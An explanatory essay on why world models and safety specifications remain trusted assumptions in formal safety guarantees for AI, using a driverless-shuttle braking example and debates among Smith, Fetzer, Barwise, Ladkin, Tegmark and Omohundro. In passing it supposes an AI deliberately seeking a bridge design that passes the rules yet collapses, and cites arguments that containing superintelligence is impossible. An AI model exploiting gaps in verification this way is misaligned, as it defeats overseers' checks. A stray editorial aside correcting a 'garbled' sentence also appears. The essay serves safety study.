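# Why world models and safety specifications stay in the trusted base of AI guarantees

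## What a safety guarantee about an AI system says and what it assumes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine meets a stated requirement. Chip designers and engineers who write aircraft control software use it. A proof covers every case that its mathematics describes, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Several groups of AI researchers now want such proofs for AI systems, especially those that act on their own where a mistake can kill someone.

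*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these efforts a common name and definition. It argues that testing can miss serious faults however long it continues. It cites ChatGPT, which evaluators tested for several months before its release and whose safeguards users got around within a day of it.

A guarantee in the sense used by Dalrymple and colleagues needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is the program that checks a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues use "verifier" more broadly, to include programs that produce an upper bound on the probability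 of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time grows. A full proof is the strongest case, and the weaker cases require us to trust everything that a full proof does.

Their appendix states the definition in symbols. A policy π is the AI system, treated as a rule that maps all past observations and actions to a probability distribution over next actions. A world model m maps a state of the world and an action to a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Using a set lets the modeller leave open which distribution is right. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, which is either 0 or 1 for a yes-or-no property. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

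ψ takes a policy and a model as inputs, not the actual street, hospital or power grid. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, but the verifier cannot check whether whoever wrote the model met that requirement.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by the safety each would give. The highest level uses no world model, only a specification that must hold in every possible world. But they also say that without a model, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. Such a proof could establish that a driving system commands the brakes whenever the obstacle signal is on, but not that the car will avoid hitting a pedestrian, because that also depends on the brakes, tyres and road.

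### A shuttle that has to stop

One example is a driverless shuttle controlled by a neural network. It travels at v = 10 m/s on a level road, detects obstacles 20 m ahead, and starts braking within 0.5 s. The specification requires it to stop before reaching the obstacle.

For the half second before the brakes act, the shuttle goes on at full speed and covers 0.5v, which is 5 m. Then it slows at a constant rate a. It needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, so it covers a further v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

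0.5v + v²/(2a),

and if a is 5 m/s² this comes to 5 + 10 = 15 m. The shuttle stops with 5 m to spare.

A verifier can check all of that, together with a proof that the network commands full braking on every input in which the obstacle signal is on. The proof about the network is the hard one in practice. Suppose that somebody finds it anyway. What they have then shown is that the specification follows from the world model and a description of the system, taken together:

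world model, system description ⊢ specification

The turnstile ⊢ means that one can deduce the right-hand side from the left. Every proof of this kind has the same form, whether it concerns a shuttle or a far more capable system.

### The same formula in requirements engineering

None of this is new, and Dalrymple and colleagues do not pretend that it is: they trace the three-part design back to a problem-solving program that Newell and Simon published in 1961. A closer ancestor comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with working out what a system has to achieve before anyone builds it. Zave, a computer scientist who worked on the foundations of that field with Michael Jackson, recounts that their framework matured in a paper of 1997, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Its central formula is

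D, S ⊢ R.

D is domain knowledge, or what people know or assume about the environment. S is the specification of the machine, and R is the requirement, or what the customer wants.

Despite its name, the safety specification in an AI guarantee corresponds to Zave and Jackson's requirement R, not their specification S. S describes the machine, so its counterpart is the system description. The world model corresponds to D.

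The formula relies on a distinction between the machine to be built and the environment, which is the part of the world the machine is supposed to change. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that reproduces the definitions of the 1997 paper, separates two kinds of statement about the environment. Domain knowledge is indicative, meaning that it describes the environment as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. Requirements are optative, meaning that they describe the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. The machine's specification is also optative, but a programmer must be able to implement it directly.

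Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses the example of a lift. The machine controlling the lift interacts with the world only through what he calls shared phenomena, such as the motor switch and the sensor at each floor. The requirement is that the car stop at the floor, but the car's position is not a shared phenomenon. Showing that a program meets the requirement therefore depends on facts about the lift equipment. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor goes off. So a program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the car coasted 12 inches, the same program would leave it almost 4 inches too high, even though the proof that it cuts the motor when the sensor comes on would still hold.

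Jackson insists that the relation between the three descriptions is an entailment and not merely an implication. The plain conditional "if D and S then R" could itself be a claim about the environment, perhaps true of lifts but not a truth of logic. In an entailment, R must follow from D and S with no further knowledge of the environment, so every fact about the world that the argument uses must appear in D, where people can read and dispute it. The main benefit seems to be that the argument's list of assumptions is complete, even if none of them is true.

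(The last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The list of assumptions is then complete for the argument, even if nothing on the list is true.")

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach the formula with a traffic light. The machine never shows green in two crossing directions at once, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The requirement follows only if we also assume that drivers obey the lights and that cars work. To avoid relying on these assumptions, they suggest steel walls that pop up on red. This removes the assumption about drivers, but the argument now depends on the walls working and the power staying on.

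Their slides also list possible reasons for a failed proof: the requirement is unreasonable, the system does too little, or the engineers have not assumed enough about the environment. The last is the easiest to fix, and an engineer under pressure can make almost any proof succeed by assuming more.

### Which sentences about the shuttle anyone has proved

With the distinction in hand, one can sort the shuttle's guarantee line by line.

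| Sentence | Where it belongs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The road is level and the shuttle is travelling at 10 m/s | World model | Assumed |
| The obstacle signal comes on when an obstacle is 20 m ahead | World model | Assumed |
| The obstacle stays where it is | World model | Assumed |
| Full braking slows the shuttle at 5 m/s² | World model | Assumed |
| The network commands full braking whenever the signal is on | System description | Proved |
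| The brakes act within 0.5 s | Both | Proved for the computation, assumed for the hardware |
| If all of the above holds, the shuttle stops within 15 m | Consequence | Proved |
| Stopping short of obstacles is what "safe" ought to mean here | Choice of specification | Assumed |

The original description of the shuttle didn't say that the obstacle stays put, but the arithmetic depends on it. A cyclist riding towards the shuttle at 5 m/s covers 12.5 m in the 2.5 s that the shuttle takes to stop. Adding that to the 15 m gives 27.5 m, well over 20 m.

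The assumptions differ in how they are likely to fail. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Van Lamsweerde distinguishes properties that hold by natural law, hypotheses about local conditions, and expectations about what people will do. The relation between distance, average speed and time is a law. The 5 m/s² figure is a hypothesis, which a slippery road can falsify. The assumption that nobody steps into the road 10 m ahead is an expectation. Van Lamsweerde also requires the premises to be consistent with each other, because contradictory premises imply any conclusion, including that the shuttle is safe.

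Expectations about people can also fail because the machine may change how people behave. Jackson notes that domain knowledge has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running, so it is partly a forecast. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example similar to the shuttle, in which human drivers who get used to autonomous vehicles may drive more aggressively around them.

### The trusted base

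The assumed lines of the table belong to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold in reality but that the proof does not establish. The term comes from "trusted computing base" in computer security. Kang and Daniel Jackson dropped the word "computing" in *Dependability Arguments with Trusted Bases* because a requirement usually depends on human operators, business processes and the physical world as well as on software. Their definition counts the components responsible for a requirement, so unlike the one used here, it can include software that a proof covers.

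They ask of any such argument whether the requirement follows if every trusted component does its part, and how confident anyone can be that each component will. A proof can answer the first question. For assumptions about the environment, they suggest consulting an expert in the field.

Copying a file from one computer to another shows how a design can shrink its trusted base. In a simple design, the trusted base contains both file systems, both copying programs and the network. In a better one, the sender computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and the receiver recomputes it from the stored copy and compares the two. If the network corrupts the data, the receiver can now detect it. But the guarantee is weaker, because it says only that the file arrives intact or the receiver reports a failure. It also assumes that nobody can alter a file without changing its hash.

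Formal analysis showed that the trusted base included the sender's file system as well as the two copying programs, which at first had seemed to be all of it. If the file system misreads the file, the sender hashes the wrong contents and the two hashes still match. A proof attempt can therefore expose an assumption that careful people have missed, but it cannot show that the assumption holds in the real world.

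Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model has to be trustworthy, and suggest including uncertainty about it in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A shuttle that makes ten decisions a second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour day, so an ε of one in a million gives a bound of about 75 per cent. The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it, and that estimate becomes part of the trusted base.

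They also reply that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write one, because a regulator can challenge a stated braking rate of 5 m/s² much more easily than an engineer's general feeling that the shuttle brakes well.

### What a small proof checker leaves alone

The verifier is the only one of the three parts that engineers know how to make small. Finding a proof may take an enormous program, perhaps an AI system that nobody understands. Checking a finished proof is much easier, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a checker would take a few hundred lines of human-written code. People need to understand that code, but not the AI system or the proof. If the search program produces an invalid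 proof, a correct checker rejects it.

A proof checker reduces the trust we must place in the verifier, but not in the world model or the specification, which it takes as given. Suppose an engineer enters the shuttle's deceleration as 50 m/s² instead of 5 m/s². The modelled shuttle then brakes at about five times the acceleration of gravity and stops in 5 + 1 = 6 m. The proof is still valid, so any correct checker, however short, would accept it. Catching the error requires a road test or someone who knows how shuttles brake.

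## Why no proof can show that the world model fits the world

The shuttle's guarantee depends on the premise that full braking slows the shuttle at 5 m/s². An engineer could try to prove that figure. On a level road, the tyres can exert a braking force of at most μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, m is the shuttle's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing by m gives a maximum deceleration of μg. If μ is 0.51 and the brakes use all the available grip, the deceleration is 0.51 × 9.81, or just over 5 m/s².

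The braking rate is now a theorem, but one of its premises is that μ is 0.51. A materials scientist might derive that value from a model of rubber sliding over asphalt, but the derivation would assume a temperature, a state of wear and a dry surface. At some point, someone has to check the assumptions by observing the actual road.

The general argument takes only a few steps. Write M for the premises of a proof (the world model and the description of the system), φ for the specification and W for the actual world. A proof M ⊢ φ establishes that φ holds wherever M holds. To conclude that φ holds in the actual world, we also need

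W ⊨ M,

which means that every statement in M is true of W. The proof does not establish this. Suppose that somebody derives M from a deeper model M′. Then M is true of the world if M′ is, and we now have to trust M′. A third model might support M′ in the same way, but proofs are finite, so the chain ends in premises that nobody has derived.

Premises that need no trust would have to be true in every conceivable world, and anything that follows from them alone would be true in every conceivable world too. "The shuttle stops within 20 m" is false in a world where the road is a sheet of ice, so a proof of it needs at least one premise that excludes that world. Logic cannot settle whether the actual road is icy. Likewise, if a world model excludes any conceivable world, logic cannot settle whether the actual world is one of those it excludes.

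Some premises are less doubtful than others. Deriving the braking rate from friction may be an improvement, because an engineer can measure friction on the route itself. The proof still depends on a premise that has to be trusted, but this one is easier to check.

### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The officials who met to assess the threat did not believe it, because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflecting off the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for.

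Smith (1985) told this story in *The Limits of Correctness* and thought that a proof of the program's correctness would not have prevented the alarm. Programmers write both the program and its formal specification in terms of a model of the sky, which includes some objects and leaves out others. A correctness proof shows that the program and the specification agree, and they can agree even if the model leaves out the moon.

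Smith pictured the computer, the model and the world as three boxes in a row. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions and programs relate to models, and program verification grew out of it. But Smith said nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. He wanted computer scientists to call what they proved "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

Smith argues that a model has to leave things out to be useful, so omissions aren't simply the result of careless design. A program that doses a drug takes account of the patient's weight and ignores their taste in music, but the drug goes into the whole patient, including everything the model left out. Some omissions turn out to matter. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal often miss bicycles, and Smith once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction because the lights allowed too little time for such a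 slow vehicle.

Simulating the sky with the same model doesn't expose the error, because the simulated sky has no moon either and the program will pass. Only real use tests the model itself, and people can learn from that only if they survive their mistakes. Smith was thinking of the missile defence system that the United States was then planning. It would have needed at least ten million lines of code, and he hoped nobody would ever test it in a real war.

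### Proofs about programs and proofs about machines

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer went further, claiming in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" that program verification was impossible in principle. The article appeared in a leading computer science journal and drew a large, angry response, including accusations that the editor had published something dangerous.

Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, explained the quarrel to mathematicians. As he reports it, Fetzer argues that mathematicians can prove things conclusively about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a computer running a program is a physical object, and knowledge of any physical object's behaviour is uncertain. Fetzer concludes that nobody can prove a program will behave properly when a machine runs it. For the shuttle, this means that a proof about the network as a mathematical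 function does not cover the chip that computes it.

Three defenders of verification (Bevier, Young and a different Smith) replied that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. They said that denying any useful link between the two would mean denying that physical science is possible. But they also said they aimed for highly accurate prediction, not mathematical certainty, which concedes much of Fetzer's argument.

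The logician Barwise thought the two sides were mostly failing to distinguish a model from the thing modelled. He describes two ways of applying mathematics to the world. One can state axioms about a subject and derive theorems, which are true if the axioms are. Or one can build a mathematical model and prove theorems about it, which carry over to the world if the model fits closely enough. Both results are conditional, and Barwise observes that there is usually no way to prove that the condition holds.

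People who forget this and treat the model as the thing itself commit what he calls the Fallacy of Identification. Mathematicians treat the two as the same while they work, because their intuitions about the real thing guide them to the theorems, but it is an error to keep doing so after the proof is finished.

A letter that Barwise printed in 1990 shows how easily this happens. Computer scientist Tony Hoare had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. In the letter, MIT mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise had quoted this without Hoare's qualification "in any given environment". Barwise replied that restoring the phrase doesn't remove the ambiguity, since "environment" can mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical object that stands for them. Hoare's claim can be true in the mathematical sense, but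 Fetzer's objection applies to the physical one.

Barwise is less pessimistic than Fetzer. He argues that evidence can justify confidence in a model even where proof is unavailable, and that some models have better evidence than others. Models of computers are better supported than most because people built computers and understand them well. Models of a computer's surroundings are less well supported, especially when they have to cover what users believe, want and can physically do. The solar system, he says, is easy to model by comparison. He adds that many faults in released programs come from situations and uses that nobody anticipated, rather than from programming errors.

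By that standard, some parts of the shuttle's world model deserve much more trust than others. The model of its processor is probably excellent, and the model of its brakes is probably decent. The assumption that nobody steps into the road is the weakest of the three, and modeling the processor more carefully doesn't make up for it.

### Systems that need no model of the world

Peter Ladkin, who studied computer-related aircraft accidents, wrote the best reply to Smith. In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), he grants that a proof does not guarantee that a program will do what people intend, and says that almost everyone in software engineering agrees. He objects to the claim that, because every system is built on a model, this holds for every system.

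Ladkin contrasts a scale model of an aeroplane in a wind tunnel with the number five as a description of a bowl of five oranges. The scale model is a separate object from the aircraft, so somebody has to check whether air flows over both in the same way. The number five is arguably a feature of the bowl itself. Saying that there are five oranges leaves out their colour and weight but doesn't misrepresent them. So a system whose requirements are purely mathematical may need no model of the kind that Smith had in mind. One of Ladkin's examples is a program that has to find the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. People can check that requirement against mathematics and prove that the program meets it.

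To allow for chip failure, Ladkin suggests weakening the specification to "either the hardware has failed or the answer is right". If the answer then turns out wrong, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. Ladkin treats human operators similarly, with a specification of what will happen if they do their part.

He also has a more philosophical argument, taken from Bishop Berkeley's criticism of John Locke's theory of perception. If engineers had access to the world only through models, they could never find out whether a model resembled the world, since they would have to look at both. But they can tell that a scale model of an aeroplane is not a model of a turnip, so they must have some access to the world itself. In at least some cases, they could describe what they find there directly in the specification.

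Berkeley's argument seems right as far as it goes. It shows that people can check W ⊨ M by looking, so it is possible to know whether a model fits. But checking W ⊨ M this way is different from deducing it, because an engineer who looks at the road and writes "the road is dry" has added a premise without proving it.

The weakened specification also doesn't solve the problem for a system that has to achieve something in the world. One can rewrite the whole shuttle guarantee in Ladkin's manner to state that either the road is slippery, or the obstacle moved, or the sensor failed, or some other assumption is false, or the shuttle stops in time. We can accept that statement without trusting the world model, but it remains true even when the shuttle slides on ice into a pedestrian. Ladkin concedes that some systems depend essentially on models and that proving those correct may well be impossible.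 He gives the drug dispenser and the missile warning station as examples of systems whose fit with people's intentions may be impossible to establish precisely.

### Deriving the world model from physics

If the chain of derivations has to end somewhere, the laws of physics seem like the best place. Dalrymple and colleagues put this idea near the top of their 0-to-5 scale of world models. The middle column gives their definitions, and we have added a last column showing what must still be trusted at each level.

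| Level | World model | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions sit unstated in the training data and the implementation | That conditions in use resemble the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The simulator's predictions in new situations |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | That agreement with known models extends to new cases |
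| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts' judgement |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics | The physics, and the data about the starting state |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the surroundings, but the guarantee covers no outcomes |

A sound abstraction is a simpler model proved to allow every behaviour of a more detailed one. A level 4 model of the shuttle's brakes would allow everything that the atoms in the pads and discs can do.

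*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is the most ambitious proposal of this kind. It calls for hardware and software infrastructure in which every sensitive device, from graphics processors to DNA synthesisers, acts only after checking a proof that it complies with the rules. To cover hardware as well as software, the proofs would rest on precise models of physical devices. Tegmark and Omohundro regard this as the only path to controllable general AI, arguing that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible.

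Gaps in physics are not the main difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that quantum gravity, for instance, appears irrelevant to present AI systems, and that the best current theories seem completely accurate within certain domains. The specification can then require the system to stay inside those domains. It is reasonable to trust well-tested physics more than an engineer's braking figure.

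The computation is much harder. Nobody can compute a shuttle's behavior from its elementary particles, so the proofs would have to rely on a series of approximations, as when physicists treat a fluid as made of molecules and a molecule as made of atoms. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's open problems is to bound the errors of such approximations and turn those bounds into practical limits on what a device can do. Until that is done, each approximation is a further assumption.

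Even a perfect physical theory and unlimited computing power would not be enough to prove that a world model fits the world. Laws of motion describe how one state leads to the next, but not which state the world is in. Newton's laws hold on both dry asphalt and ice, so they can't be used alone to determine which surface a road has. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote about a molecule that may be poisonous. Whether it harms people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They say people must infer such initial conditions from data, with suitable caution about what remains unknown.

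Data come from sensors, and Tegmark and Omohundro also propose proving things about the sensors themselves. A device might monitor temperature, acceleration and electric and magnetic fields, and erase its secret keys if someone tampers with it. They would like a proof that it detects every physically possible attack. Such a proof would be valuable, but even a proof that a thermometer reads correctly requires a model of the thermometer and rests on the assumption that the real thermometer matches the model.

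### What Gödel and Turing have to do with it

Tegmark and Omohundro also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A "model" here is any mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find it.

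The inference works for structures that satisfy the axioms, and the actual world may not be one of them. Suppose the world model says only that full braking slows the shuttle by at least 1 m/s². At exactly 1 m/s², the shuttle needs 5 + 50 = 55 m to stop, so there is a structure in which it hits the obstacle, and no proof can establish that it stops within 20 m. But if the real brakes achieve 5 m/s², the real shuttle still stops in 15 m. The error can also go the other way, as it did when an engineer entered 50 m/s² and a valid proof described a shuttle that does not exist. The inference is more convincing for digital computers, because they have finitely many states and axioms can describe them exactly, but it still applies to the machine on the circuit diagram rather than the physical one.

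Gödel's first incompleteness theorem raises a separate problem, because no consistent and effectively stated set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, lists incompleteness and incomputability among five reasons why complete control of a superintelligent system is unattainable.

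These results limit what a verifier can do, and engineers can often work around them. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but an engineer needs a proof about only one program and can design that program to make a proof easy to find. A gatekeeper can refuse to run any program that lacks a proof, although this will block some safe programs.

A world model can fail to match the world even when the proof is easy to verify. Calculating the shuttle's stopping distance takes only school arithmetic, which Gödel's and Turing's results do not affect, but the proof still cannot establish whether the road is wet. Conversely, a completely accurate world model would not help a verifier solve the halting problem. An argument against one of these limits therefore does not weaken the other.

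### Proving safety in every possible world

If a specification holds in all possible worlds, as level 5 requires, it holds in ours, and nobody has to find out which one that is.

Few specifications can be satisfied in every possible world. In the notation of Dalrymple and colleagues, a policy π would have to satisfy ψ(π, m) = 1 for every world m. But there is a logically possible world m* in which every action, including braking, leads straight to a collision. If the specification forbids collisions, ψ(π, m*) = 0 for every policy π, so no policy satisfies it in all worlds. The same argument applies to any specification that forbids some outcome in the world, because there is always a possible world in which that outcome happens whatever the policy does.

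Excluding m* by admitting only worlds that obey the laws of physics makes those laws premises again and returns the guarantee to level 4. The larger the set of worlds a modeller admits, the fewer assumptions the guarantee needs, but the less can be proved. Modellers use over-approximation, which admits more behaviour than the real system shows, to look for a useful point between the extremes.

Some specifications about inputs and outputs are still worth having. Dalrymple and colleagues list several tasks that need no complex world model, such as building a computer that provably nobody can log into without the correct credentials. The proof would cover every sequence of keystrokes but not a guard who sells his password, and it would still assume that the chip runs the program as written. They also suggest combining strict models of engineered parts, such as sensors, with weaker models of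 people in the same system.

### Putting the chance of error into the guarantee

Another response is to admit that the world model may be wrong and to put a number on that risk, as the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ does. The proof applies as long as the model has been right at every step so far. The probability of this is at least 1 − ε after one step, at least (1 − ε)² after two, and at least (1 − ε)ⁿ after n. For small ε, the bound is close to e^(−nε), so it depends mainly on the product nε. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, the product is 1 and the bound is about 0.37. So even if the model has a 99.99 per cent chance of being right at each step, the guarantee for the whole run is below 50 per cent. For a 99 per cent guarantee over the same 10,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in a million.

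The bound is pessimistic in one respect, since many errors in a model do no harm. But it is also too optimistic, because multiplying the probabilities assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most ε whatever happened before. If we know only that each step, taken by itself, goes wrong with probability at most ε, the safe bound is 1 − nε. In the example, that bound is zero, because every run might contain exactly one error, at a step that varies from run to run.

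Testing could supply an estimate of ε. If N independent trials show no error, then the error rate is below roughly 3/N with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that ε is below one in a million would therefore take about three million steps without an error, under the same conditions as in use. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar inference, that a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once in a million miles. The test is only modest evidence for this, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37 per cent of the time.

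An ε estimated from tests also depends on future use resembling those tests. Dalrymple and colleagues say that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and that people should assume such a shift will occur. They give this as a reason not to rely on tests alone, but it is an equally good reason to doubt any ε estimated from tests.

A more refined version replaces the single ε with Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over many candidate world models and shifts it towards those that predict the data well. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it because many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations, while a spread of models can represent uncertainty. They also note that the exact calculation is usually intractable, so one has to approximate it. Even an exact answer would depend on which models the modeller considered and how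 probable each seemed at the start, and the calculation could not add a feature, such as a moon, that every candidate left out.

### Whether moving the trust is worth the trouble

Critics of guaranteed safety emphasize this problem. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds complains that a world model, a specification and a verifier only move the safety problem around, because someone still has to convince him that the model matches reality well enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, by asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. He does not oppose formal methods. He maintained Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use, and he wants verification to remain part of a mixed portfolio.

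The defenders largely accept the description. They reply that every approach to AI safety rests on beliefs about the world. This is certainly true of threat modelling, since a list of threats is limited by the knowledge of whoever draws it up. ARIA, the British research agency that employed Dalrymple when the paper appeared, wrote in a revised programme thesis of May 2026 that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Both sides agree that some trust remains, but they disagree about whether it is easier to deal with when it is placed in a formal model. The answer probably differs from one subject to another.

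Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that formal verification works for much of the physical world. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, models and starting data accurate enough for strong guarantees would be very hard to obtain. Engineers and applied mathematicians have known this for decades, and he finds it puzzling that advocates of proofs mostly dismiss it.

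Omohundro replied to Dickson that the fundamental laws governing everyday life are known, and that engineers already build reliable things from precise models. His main example is bridges. An AI could design a bridge, prove that the design follows the accepted engineering rules, and give the proof to anyone who wanted to check it rather than take an expert's word.

The history of bridges supports the use of models. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers achieved this without any proof that the theory fitted the world, by learning from theory, measurements and many bridges, including those that collapsed.

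But the theorem in Omohundro's example is that the design follows the rules, not that the bridge will stand. Engineers trust the rules because they have worked for designs by people who wanted their bridges to stay up. A program that searches millions of designs for the cheapest one that passes might choose a shape that no engineer would have drawn and for which the rules don't work. An AI trying to make the bridge collapse could look for such a shape on purpose.

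Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to doubts about accuracy. In the most worrying scenarios, an AI carries out complicated plans very reliably. They argue that if it can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument has some force, but an AI can succeed with a model that is accurate only along the path it has chosen, while a guarantee needs one that covers every path. People also have to be able to read the guarantee's model, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

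DNA synthesis is the hardest test in the dispute. Tegmark and Omohundro envisage synthesis machines that will not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Omohundro has since described a more modest scheme, in which the machine makes only sequences that a governing body has declared safe and cryptographically signed. Engineers might well prove that a machine checks signatures, because that requires no biology, but the assurance that a signed sequence is harmless would depend on the judgement of the people who signed it.

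## Why no proof can show that the specification says what people meant

A governing body that signs DNA sequences as harmless needs biology to predict what each sequence will do. It also has to decide which effects count as harm, and biology can't settle that. So a guarantee can fail even if its world model is perfect, because the safety specification may not match what people wanted.

To prove that a specification φ captures what they meant, engineers would need to state what they meant formally, as φ′, and φ′ would then have to match their intention too. A proof only compares one formal text with another, so at some point people have to read a text and judge whether it says what they meant, just as the derivations about the world ended in unproved premises.

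Checking whether a specification says what people meant is harder than checking a world model. A road has some coefficient of friction whether or not anyone has measured it, and a measurement can show that the model is wrong. Intentions are informal, people disagree about them, and sometimes nobody has yet formed the intention that the specification is supposed to match.

Legal philosophers have long studied this problem. In "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart says that legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims are indeterminate partly for that reason. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The legislators had cars and buses in mind, and decided that quiet mattered more than letting them in. They never weighed quiet against a child's fun in an electric toy car, so no earlier decision settles whether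 the rule bans it. Whoever decides that case makes the rule's aim more definite.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, thought that Hart conceded too little. He asked about a military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to cover it. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart believed that a rule has a core of clear applications and an uncertain fringe, while Fuller insisted that a rule's wording alone could never determine a legal outcome.

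Even Hart's milder view poses a problem for formal specifications. A judge can ask what a rule was for, but a verifier applies the text as written. Hart criticised lawyers who freeze the meaning of a rule so that nobody has to choose again, because they settle future cases "in the dark". Anyone who writes a formal specification has to do the same, since a proof needs a fixed meaning.

### Translating "the shuttle must not harm anyone"

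The shuttle's owners presumably want it not to harm anyone. The specification requires it to stop before reaching an obstacle, which is a sensible translation of that goal but leaves out several things.

One is the passengers. A braking rate of 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration of gravity. A standing passenger who isn't holding on keeps moving forward while the cabin slows. If we ignore friction with the floor, after one second the passenger has moved 2.5 m towards the front and is travelling at 5 m/s relative to the seats.

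The specification also leaves out the traffic behind the shuttle. Suppose a car follows 10 m back at the same speed, its driver takes 1.5 s to react, and it brakes as hard as the shuttle. Once the shuttle's brakes act, the shuttle stops in 10 m. The car needs 25 m, 15 m while its driver reacts and 10 m while it brakes. It has only 20 m, the 10 m gap plus the shuttle's stopping distance, so it hits the shuttle at about 7 m/s even though the shuttle has met its specification.

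A third loss comes from the word "obstacle". If it means anything that triggers the obstacle signal, the specification does not cover a child lying in the road whom the sensor fails to classify as an obstacle, and the shuttle may drive on. If it means any solid object in the road, the specification covers the child, but the guarantee depends on the world model's assumption that the sensor detects all such objects. The engineers can choose whether the weakness is in the specification or in the world model.

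Adding the missing people to the specification raises new questions. Suppose the engineers protect passengers by limiting braking to 2 m/s². From 10 m/s, the shuttle now needs 5 + 25 = 30 m to stop, but it detects obstacles at only 20 m. Slowing to 8 m/s would satisfy both requirements, since 4 + 16 = 20 m, but with no margin. Somebody has to decide whether every journey should take longer or passengers should put up with a jolt in emergencies. Nobody can work out the answer from the phrase "must not harm anyone" or from measurements of the road.

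People also disagree about what counts as "harm". *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) reports that safety engineers have for decades used the word to mean physical harm to people, property and the environment, while governments and researchers now press them to include systemic harms that AI systems reinforce. In the wider sense, a shuttle company that leaves poor districts off its route might count as harmful even if its shuttles are physically safe.

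### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would give if it succeeded. The middle column follows their definitions, and the last column lists what people still have to trust.

| Level | Specification | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | That the developers' unstated aims are good and that the system meets them |
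| 1 | A pool of human judges rates the system by intuition | The judges, and that they saw the behaviour that matters |
| 2 | Natural language, which an opaque AI system interprets | The wording, and the AI's reading of it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal statements of limited properties | The translation, and that these properties cover the dangers that matter |
| 4 | Logic at the top, with neural networks that recognise some human concepts | The logic, the networks and their training data |
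| 5 | Many parts that AI writes and people audit | The auditors' grasp of each part and of how the parts combine |
| 6 | Hand-written formal statements of comprehensive properties | The translation, and that the authors left nothing important out |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | That such an encoding exists, and that this is it |

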